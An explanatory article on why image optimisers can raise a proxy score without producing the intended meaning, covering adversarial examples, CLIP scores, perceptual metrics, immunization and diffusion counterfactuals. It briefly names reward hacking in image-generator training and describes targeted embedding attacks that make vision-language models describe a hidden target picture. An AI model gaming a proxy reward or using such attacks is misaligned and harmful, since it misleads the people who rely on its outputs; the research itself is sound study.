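# When images satisfy a proxy score but lack the intended meaning

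## What does it mean for an image to meet a score without the intended meaning?

Much of the software that makes, alters or attacks images works by optimisation. A program computes a number from a picture, then repeatedly makes small changes that raise or lower it. The number stands in for something harder to compute, such as whether the picture shows a cat or whether an edit followed its instruction. The number can improve even when the picture doesn't gain the intended meaning. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) started an optimiser from a picture of a dog and had it raise a score for how well the picture matched the text "A photo of a cat". The score rose and the colours shifted a little, but the picture still showed the dog.

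A *proxy objective* is the number that an optimiser raises or lowers in place of the goal people care about, here the text-matching score. The *intended effect* is the change that the proxy objective stands for, either in what the image shows or in what someone can do with it. Here, it is a cat where the dog was. A *semantic failure* occurs when the optimiser meets the proxy objective without producing the intended effect. An optimiser can also fail by getting stuck at a low cat score, but that failure is visible in the score. After a semantic failure the score is high, so anyone who checks only the score will wrongly conclude that the image shows a cat.

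This pattern is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The nearest term in machine learning is reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) describe it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward at the expense of the true objective. They studied it in the training of image generators, but semantic failure can also occur without training, as in the dog example, where every network stayed fixed and only the picture changed.

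### Pixels, raw scores and margins

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of $h$ by $w$ pixels as a vector of $hw$ brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three such values per pixel. Inception v3, one of the image classifiers the paper attacks, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each input is a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions, and changing the image moves that point.

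A classifier turns that vector $x$ into one raw score, or logit, for each class it knows. A further function converts the raw scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The *margin* of a target class $t$ is its raw score minus the highest raw score of any other class:

$$m_t(x) = Z(x)_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z(x)_i$$

Suppose a picture scores 9 for dog, 7 for wolf and 4 for cat. The cat margin is 4 − 9 = −5, and the label changes to cat when an alteration pushes the margin above zero. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for forcing a chosen wrong label and found that penalising a negative margin worked best. The best objective gave results about three times better than the worst, judged by how little the image had to change. Attackers still follow this margin, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses that to defend against them. It multiplies all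 the raw scores by a random positive number, which leaves the label unchanged but makes the attacker's objective fluctuate.

Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *A Principled Approach for Generating Adversarial Images under Non-Smooth Dissimilarity Metrics*, note that researchers commonly optimise the network's training loss as a surrogate for the boundary between its labels. The loss is then a proxy for the label, which is itself a proxy for what the picture shows. A better objective can close the gap between loss and label, and the margin works well for this, but it does not narrow the gap between label and content, where semantic failure arises.

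### Distances between pictures, and between pictures and words

A network also produces long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations, on the way to an answer. An *embedding* is the list by which a network represents an image or a text, and a *feature distance* is the distance between two images measured on such internal numbers instead of on pixels. An optimiser can work on this distance directly. The classic version comes from Sabour and colleagues, whose method *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) sets out as

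$$\min_{I}\ \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

Here $I_s$ is the source image, $I_g$ is the guide image, and $\phi_k$ gives the activations at layer $k$. The constraint keeps the change in each pixel's value below $\delta$. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the result as an image that looks like the source but has hidden-layer activations that resemble those of the guide.

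CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining, extends the idea to words. It consists of a text network and an image network whose embeddings share one space, and its training pushed related texts and images towards high similarity. The *CLIP score* of a text $T$ and an image $I$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$s(T, I) = \frac{\langle f_{\text{text}}(T),\, f_{\text{image}}(I) \rangle}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(T) \rVert \, \lVert f_{\text{image}}(I) \rVert}$$

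This is the score that rose even though the picture still showed a dog. It is a single number for the whole picture, and its formula doesn't require any particular object to be present.

Two other measures say how alike two pictures look, and researchers use them mostly to evaluate results. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

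$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

In PSNR, MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A higher PSNR, in decibels, means a closer match. Because PSNR treats each pixel independently, it can miss differences that people notice. For example, blurring changes a picture's look a great deal but its pixel values only a little. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) uses this standard example to motivate its own measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity).

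LPIPS is a feature distance calibrated on human judgments. It passes both images through a network, normalises the activations at each position in several layers, weights the channels, and adds up the squared differences:

$$\text{LPIPS}(A, B) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \lVert w_l \odot (a_{l,p} - b_{l,p}) \rVert^2$$

Here $a_{l,p}$ and $b_{l,p}$ are the normalised activations of images $A$ and $B$ at position $p$ of layer $l$, which has $N_l$ positions, and the channel weights $w_l$ come from the human data. In the main test, people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The whole dataset holds about 484,000 judgments. On agreement with people's choices in this test, plain pixel distance scored 63.2%, ordinary classification networks scored between 67% and 69% before any calibration, and people scored only 73.9%.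 Network features therefore track human perception better than pixels do, though the gain is a few points on a task where people often disagree.

Zhang and colleagues had people compare patches of 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep high-level meaning out of the comparison. A large LPIPS distance is therefore evidence that two pictures look different, but poor evidence that they show different things.

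### Climbing a score within a budget

For most of these scores, a program can compute the gradient, which shows how slightly brightening each pixel would change the score. *Gradient ascent* repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the score, recomputing the gradient after each change. With no limit on the changes, the resulting image can be very unlike any photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used gradient ascent and evolutionary search to produce images that people could not recognise but that classifiers labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

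A *perturbation budget* sets such a limit. It is the largest change allowed to any pixel, or to the image as a whole. Under the most common version, a budget of 0.03 lets every brightness value move by up to 0.03, roughly 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and lets all of them move at once. *Projected gradient descent* is the usual way to search inside the budget. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, and written here for a score $s$ to be raised, each step is

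$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x s(x^{(k)}))\big)$$

The sign keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ cuts back any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. With $\alpha$ at 0.005 and $\epsilon$ at 0.03, a pixel that keeps moving the same way reaches its limit after six steps and stays there. ("Descent" is a convention. Lowering a loss and raising its negative are the same operation.)

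Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from as many as 100,000 random points around individual images from two datasets of small images, and the final losses were close together. The search is therefore dependable, at least for classifiers of that kind, and a weak optimiser is unlikely to be the reason when the label changes but the object does not. The budget is less dependable, because it stands in for "a person would see no difference", and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure perfectly captures similarity as humans perceive it.

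Text-guided editing usually works differently. It uses a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to remove noise. To edit a photograph, a typical system compresses it into a smaller array called a latent and adds noise. Then, at each of a series of timesteps, a network predicts the noise from the current latent and the text prompt, and the system removes part of that noise. Decoding the last latent gives the edited picture. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, write the whole process as $f_\theta(x_0, c)$, for a source image $x_0$ and a prompt $c$. Because the process involves chance, the same photograph and prompt can yield many different valid edits.

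### Success and failure depend on the purpose

An unchanged dog with a high cat score is a useless edit. To somebody attacking a classifier it is exactly the right result. Which outcomes count as semantic failures depends on the intended effect:

| Task | Proxy objective | Intended effect | Semantic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification attack | Margin of a wrong class | The model mislabels a picture that people would describe as before | The picture really comes to show the new class |
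| Counterfactual image | Margin of another class, with as little change as possible | The picture really belongs to the other class | The label changes and the object does not |
| Text-guided edit | CLIP score or a similar measure | The picture shows what the text asks for | The score rises and the requested change is missing |
| Immunization against AI editing | Distance between the edits of the protected and unprotected picture | Nobody can obtain a usable version of the requested edit | The output looks different and the edit still happens |
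| Targeted attack on a vision-language model | Similarity between the embeddings of the altered picture and a target picture | The model describes the target's content | The embeddings match and the target's content does not come across |

The product of a successful misclassification attack is an *adversarial example*, an input altered so that a model's output changes although a person would still describe the input as before. Its relation to the counterfactual image is closer than the table suggests. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that both solve the same problem: find the input $x'$ nearest to $x$ that the network assigns to a different class $y'$,

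$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq f(x)$$

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to an input that would change a model's output. For a bank's lending model, it can helpfully tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. For a photograph, the same computation tends to produce a faint pattern of changed pixels and a baffling new label. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed this kind of explanation, attributed the problem to ill-suited distance measures and to adversarial images lying outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel, which is about as small as a change can get, can flip a label and still explain nothing. Some adversarial images also keep working after someone prints and photographs them, so it is hard to call them impossible. Browne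 and Swift argue instead that the image changes fail as explanations because the redness of one pixel, unlike an applicant's income, means nothing to people.

The equivalence holds mathematically, so nobody can tell from the formula alone whether the output will be a good counterfactual or an adversarial example. The explanation is less certain, because Browne and Swift ran no experiment and because people judge a picture as a whole, so pixels that mean nothing individually might still together depict a cat.

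*Immunization* adds a faint perturbation to a photograph so that AI editors fail on it. The perturbation $\delta$ is usually chosen to make the edit of the protected photograph, $f_\theta(x_0 + \delta, c)$, as different as possible from the edit of the original, $f_\theta(x_0, c)$. Dong and colleagues object that the edit of the original is only one of many valid edits, so being far from it proves little. When they edited a portrait with the prompt "make her a witch", the unprotected version gained heavy witch make-up. Two existing protection methods led to edits with widely different PSNR values against that reference, 14.50 and 21.32, but both edits still showed a witch, with features such as a pointed hat instead of the make-up. Dong and colleagues therefore count immunization as successful only if the output fails to match the prompt or is too damaged to use. Under this definition, a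 picture that still shows a witch counts as a success if the damage makes it useless to an abuser.

The problem persists. In the comparisons in *SPIN* (2026), many earlier methods mainly added texture-like patterns or slight colour shifts and left the requested edits largely intact. Both works promote their own protection method, which is a reason for some caution about how they present competing methods, but the objection to the distance measure holds whichever method performs best.

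In a targeted attack on a vision-language model, which takes a picture and answers in text, the attacker alters one picture until its embedding resembles that of another, hoping that the attacked model will describe the second. The intended meaning therefore has to appear in the model's description, since a person looking at the altered picture should still see the original. A closer match between embeddings does not guarantee this. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared matching schemes and found that the one with the highest similarity had the lowest success rate. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) tests for the intended meaning by having the attacked model describe the altered picture and the target picture in at most 20 words each. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. It is instructed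 to favour a shared main subject and ignore fine detail, so an altered street scene can score well against a photograph of a terrier if the attacked model's description of the scene mentions any dog.

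## Why can a score rise while a person sees no change?

Small changes to all of an image's pixel values, each too small to see, can add up to a large change in its score. We can calculate this effect exactly for a linear score, the simplest kind.

### Many small changes add up

A linear score multiplies each of an image's $n$ values by a weight and adds up the products, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. A perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Suppose the perturbation budget lets each value move by at most $\epsilon$. The $i$-th product grows most when $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$, and it then adds $\epsilon |w_i|$. The best perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$, which raises the score by

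$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 1/255, a single step in an ordinary image file, each value adds only about 0.00004 to the score, but together they add 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In the earlier example, the cat score was 5 below the dog score. If these weights gave the difference between the two scores, changing every value by one step would make the cat score higher.

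Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 1/255, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{0.01}{255} \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.015$$

Both perturbations change every value by the same amount, so a viewer would hardly notice either, but the coordinated one changes the score 388 times as much. If the weights are equal in size, this ratio is the square root of $n$, so it grows with the size of the image.

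Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why classifiers are easy to fool. They tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by at most 0.25, which left the digits readable, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### From linear scores to deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that barely perceptible changes could make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of photographs "ostrich". They also tested a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It still classified 51% of the digits correctly when strong random noise made them hardly readable, but targeted distortions about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

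Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary images, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues found broad regions instead, which they could reach by moving in roughly the right direction. For a deep network, the gradient $g$ of the score takes the place of the weights:

$$s(x + \delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

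"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A single step changed each input value by 0.1 in the direction that raises the training loss, given by the sign of the gradient. The network mislabelled 87% of the altered pictures and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

Depth can also magnify a change. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could stretch the difference between two inputs. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Real perturbations may not come near this overall limit, but a small one would have ruled out adversarial examples.

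In a deep network, $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$ is only a local estimate, because a typical deep network is linear only in pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. The network's response also changed slope more often along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. The contrast between coordinated and random changes still holds in deep networks.

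### Predictive patterns that people do not perceive

The linear argument leaves open why training produces networks that respond to such faint patterns in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

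$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict an image's label, but a faint perturbation of the image can make it unreliable. A dog's ears remain recognisable after such a change, whereas a faint texture that is common in dog photographs may not survive it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours whichever pattern predicts best, whether or not people can see it.

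To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the invisible patterns matched the labels. They chose a target class for each training picture and changed the picture until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. For CIFAR-10, they limited the overall size of the change to 0.5, or about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly. They then labelled the picture with the target class, so a person might see a dog labelled "frog". Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

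| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from nine ImageNet animal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, every class moved to the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence because every dog in that training set had the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible animal would have labelled real dogs as frogs and scored close to zero. It scored 43.7% because the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 tests and got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect holds, though the second figure is well below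 the original.

A person would call the network too sensitive, but it is doing well by the standard of its training, because the perturbation adds the kind of evidence that predicted the label in the training data. An optimiser can therefore raise a cat score by adding many features that predict "cat" without drawing anything a person would recognise as one.

Researchers disagree about whether people can interpret these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) argues that some non-robust features are tied to visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they look. In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021), Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya limited changes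 by structural similarity instead of pixel distance, and the changes then fell mostly on the regions that mattered for classification. But a perturbation's location doesn't show that it is meaningful to people, because it can cover a dog's face without making the face look any more like a cat's.

### Changes that the score does not register

A picture can also change completely while its score stays the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as class scores and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the 1,000 scores of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the classifier in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of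 the first.

This classifier was about as accurate as ordinary ones, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet against 30.4% for the widely used ResNet-18. The result did not depend on reversibility either. Jacobsen and colleagues optimised pictures for ResNet-152, an ordinary network, until its 1,000 scores for them approximately matched its scores for quite different pictures.

Compared with the photograph it resembles, such a picture shows that the network is too sensitive, because the scores have changed though the content has not. Comparing it with the photograph whose scores it shares shows too much invariance, since the network gives the same scores to different content. A picture can have all 1,000 scores of a real cat photograph and contain no cat. Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, because it rewards a network for finding enough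 evidence to predict the label but not for using the object's other defining features.

Reducing one mismatch can make the other worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits so that people would read a different digit, and had 40 people label the results. They then tested a robust classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. On 100 digits that a program had altered within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, agreement with people's labels fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but changes within its limit could turn one digit into another, so the guarantee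 forced the classifier to keep an answer that had become wrong.

When the program's alterations changed which digit people saw, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time, while five robust classifiers agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. The alterations were allowed to be larger than some of those five were designed to withstand. The study used MNIST because it was the only image dataset at the time with classifiers that could withstand such large changes, so the size of the effect on photographs remains uncertain.

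A better measure of change would solve this problem only if it placed any two pictures of the same class closer together than any two of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone who had one could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. So no simple perturbation budget can guarantee that every change within it preserves a picture's meaning.

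### Why more confidence is not more meaning

One might still hope that a very high score is safer than a barely sufficient one. A classifier's confidence in class $k$, however, is only what the softmax function makes of its raw scores:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{Z_k}}{\sum_i e^{Z_i}}$$

When only two classes are in contention and the margin between them is $m$, the leading class gets a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-m})$. A margin of 5 gives 99.3%, and a margin of 10 gives 99.995%. The formula does not measure whether the picture resembles any photograph.

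In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues evolved unrecognisable images, some of which earned 99.99% confidence. Changing pixels independently produced static, with a median confidence of 21.59% across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Evolving small formulas that draw regular patterns raised the median to 88.11%, about the level of natural photographs. Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. In many of the images, removing some of the repeated elements lowered the confidence slightly. The extra buttons had raised the score, although no real remote control has so many rows of them.

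Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only learns to divide the space of images among its classes. Each class gets a far larger region than its real photographs occupy, and a picture deep inside that region gets a confident label whatever it looks like. A model that also estimated how probable an image is could assign such pictures lower confidence, but the researchers could not test this because generative models of the time could not handle ImageNet. They also trained classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but on MNIST, 15 rounds of this training made no difference.

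When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST digits, without searching for images that would fool it, the network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of the samples. Networks of radial basis functions, which respond only near particular learned points, made no such errors. They were often wrong on adversarial digits, but their average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. They also generalise poorly, which is one reason they did not replace ordinary networks. Still, the comparison suggests that ordinary networks are falsely confident because their scores keep rising in a direction that favours a digit, even far beyond the range of real images.

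Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, optimised a photograph of an arctic fox towards the label "radio", continuing well past the decision boundary. Three versions had raw scores for "radio" of about 100, 500 and 4,000. Across the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the highest raw score was about 23 for "radio" and about 52 for any class. The softmax confidence was 1 for all three versions, because a computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 once the margin is large enough.

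Confidence can also stay flat while optimisation continues to have an effect. When Ozbulak and colleagues raised the scores of two wrong classes together, confidence stayed near 0.6 while the altered pictures fooled a second network more and more often. The extra optimisation therefore had a real effect, but on networks rather than human viewers. A score 170 times higher than that of any real radio photograph does not mean that an image looks more like a radio. If anything, it shows that the optimiser has produced an image unlike any the classifier was trained on.

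### How well the explanations hold up

The number of dimensions explains how invisible changes can have a large effect, but it does not make this failure inevitable. Some theorists argued that, for certain kinds of data, every decision boundary must pass close to most images, so no classifier could resist small perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues reply that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets with just as many dimensions.

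*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proposes a different explanation, that a class boundary extends beyond the set of natural images and can tilt so that it lies very close to that set. The paper attributes this to overfitting. The explanation fits the fooling images, which don't look like photographs, but it fits the relabelling experiment badly, because a second network should not learn to recognise real photographs from accidents of overfitting in the first.

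Networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features, which also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations made for one network and then slightly enlarged gave the other an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. But predictive patterns cannot explain all adversarial examples. In a 2019 comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing.

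Crawford and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples exploit bugs, meaning quirks of one particular network, rather than patterns in the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether each adversarial picture also moved the copies' average output. If it did, they attributed the perturbation to patterns in the data, and if it barely did, they called the picture a bug. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255, 64% of successful adversarial examples moved the copies by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real pictures of the two classes. The share was 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, a common budget in this research. The method assumes that separately trained copies learn the same things from the data, so it would mistake a quirk common to all networks of one design for a pattern in the data.

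Both kinds of weakness are therefore real, and which one an optimiser exploits depends largely on its budget. They also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights do little harm, cut the share of bugs at a budget of 1/255 from 64% to 28%, but the average perturbation needed to exploit patterns in the data stayed at 0.013. Anyone who optimises the score a little harder can therefore still exploit those patterns after the network's quirks have been reduced.

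Other recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, reads 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. The directions $v_i$ that stand for different features cannot then all be at right angles, and a reading of feature $j$ picks up traces of the others:

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$

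Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that most features are absent from any given natural image, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate combinations that natural images never produce. If 100 other features each have a strength of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.05 with feature $j$, they add 0.5 to its reading. This is the same linear sum as before, but inside the network. This account also makes the older ones easier to reconcile, because each feature may be a genuine predictor even though the combination lies outside the set of natural images.

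*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) concludes from experiments that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. It also shows that training on adversarial examples reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that this happens because such training drops the features that interfere most with others. The paper tests this explanation on artificial data in which the researchers had decided beforehand which features were robust, but it still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

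## When does raising a classifier's score for a class really change the object?

A counterfactual image should really show its new class, but it solves the same formal problem as an adversarial example, so something outside the formula must separate them. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the altered quantities mean to people. They conclude that nobody can explain an image classifier until researchers learn to read meanings in its hidden layers. Others still work with pixels but change how they search for the image. Some add a generative model that keeps the picture plausible, and some raise the score of a *robust classifier*, which is trained to keep its answer under small worst-case changes.

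### How a classifier steers a diffusion model

To generate a picture from scratch, a diffusion model starts from pure noise, $x_T$. At each step $t$ its network computes a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t, t)$ and a covariance $\Sigma_\theta(x_t, t)$ for the slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$, and the program draws that picture at random from the corresponding normal distribution. A model trained without labels can produce a picture of anything in its training data. *Classifier guidance*, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, steers the process towards a class $y$ by shifting the mean:

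$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + s\, \Sigma_\theta(x_t, t)\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

Here $s$ scales the classifier's gradient. Each step moves the picture towards both greater plausibility and a higher classifier score. The finished pictures approximately follow a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$. Suppose two pictures are equally plausible and the classifier gives them leopard probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With $s = 1$ the first is 1.5 times as likely to appear as the second, and with $s = 10$ it is 58 times as likely.

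To make a counterfactual from a photograph, the program adds noise up to the middle of the schedule and starts the guided denoising there, so the rough layout survives. An ordinary classifier has never seen noisy pictures, however, and its gradient on them is of little use. Many methods therefore pass it the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean picture,

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

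where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises.

Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that one can read guidance as an adversarial attack, since attackers follow the same gradients. This casts doubt on two standard measures of picture quality that depend on the classifier Inception, because guided pictures might do well on both by fooling it. The Inception Score rises when Inception labels the pictures confidently. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares Inception's features for generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

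Ho and Salimans tested this worry by removing the classifier. They trained one network to predict the noise both with a class label $c$ and without it, and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

On 128×128 ImageNet images, a weight $w$ of 0.3 lowered the FID from 7.27 to 2.43, and a weight of 4 raised the Inception Score from 82 to 421. Good scores on these measures therefore do not require an attack. The experiment does not show whether guidance by a classifier's gradient is such an attack. Testing that requires models that took no part in the guidance.

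### How often the picture changes class

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran such a test. They took 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes, among them cheetah, alp and burrito, and steered every photograph towards eleven target classes. They repeated this for seven classifiers and four variants of the method, which makes 92,400 generated pictures. If $c(x)$ is the picture made from photograph $x$, $f$ the guiding classifier, $f_o$ another classifier and $y_t$ the target class, the two main measures are

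$$\text{TA} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[f(c(x)) = y_t] \qquad\qquad \text{OTA} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[f_o(c(x)) = y_t]$$

*Target accuracy* (TA) is the share of pictures to which the guiding classifier gives the target label, so it measures how often the optimiser met its proxy objective. *Oracle target accuracy* (OTA) is the same share for a *held-out model*, one that played no part in the optimisation. The counterfactual literature calls such a model an oracle, though it is only a convenient substitute for a human judge.

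The main results concern the target class closest in meaning to each source class, such as leopard for cheetah or carbonara for mashed potato. Half of the runs, including those with the base set-up, used a separate robust classifier to guide the changes to the image, through a projection explained below. The held-out ranges in the table exclude this classifier's outputs because it was part of the optimisation.

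| Guiding classifier | TA with robust helper | Held-out OTA with helper | TA without helper | Held-out OTA without helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 38–43% | 98% | 6–10% |
| UNet, trained on noisy pictures | 99% | 48–57% | 95% | 21–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 36–54% | 83% | 5–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 41–64% | 71% | 6–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–17% | 57% | 1–3% |
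| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

Without the helper, AlexNet gave the target label to 98% of its pictures, and the held-out models agreed on at most a tenth of them. Judged by the held-out models, almost all of these pictures are semantic failures, even though the diffusion model that made them could have drawn the target animal. With the helper, AlexNet, ConvNeXt and Swin met their own objective in 90% to 99% of cases, but held-out models still mostly agreed less than half the time. The robust classifier met its objective less often than those three, but held-out models agreed on about 70% of its pictures.

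The robust classifier's pictures also changed more, with an average LPIPS distance from the originals of 0.38, compared with 0.29 to 0.32 for AlexNet, UNet, ConvNeXt and Swin. Their FID was worse too, at 1.87 against 0.8 to 1.16, so some of the larger changes made the pictures look less like real photographs.

In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) suggest that the diffusion model does not prevent the failure because it pulls the picture towards natural images, while an ordinary classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest region with the target label. For such a classifier, that region often lies imperceptibly close to a natural image of the original class. A picture there already looks natural and has the target label, so neither pull moves it further towards images of real leopards.

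Results are worse when the target class is less related to the original. When Väth and colleagues steered photographs towards such classes, for example from cheetah to pizza, the robust classifier's target accuracy fell to 68% and held-out agreement fell to between 45% and 54%. Even with the helper, AlexNet still classified 96% of its pictures as the target class, while held-out models did so for 21% or 22%.

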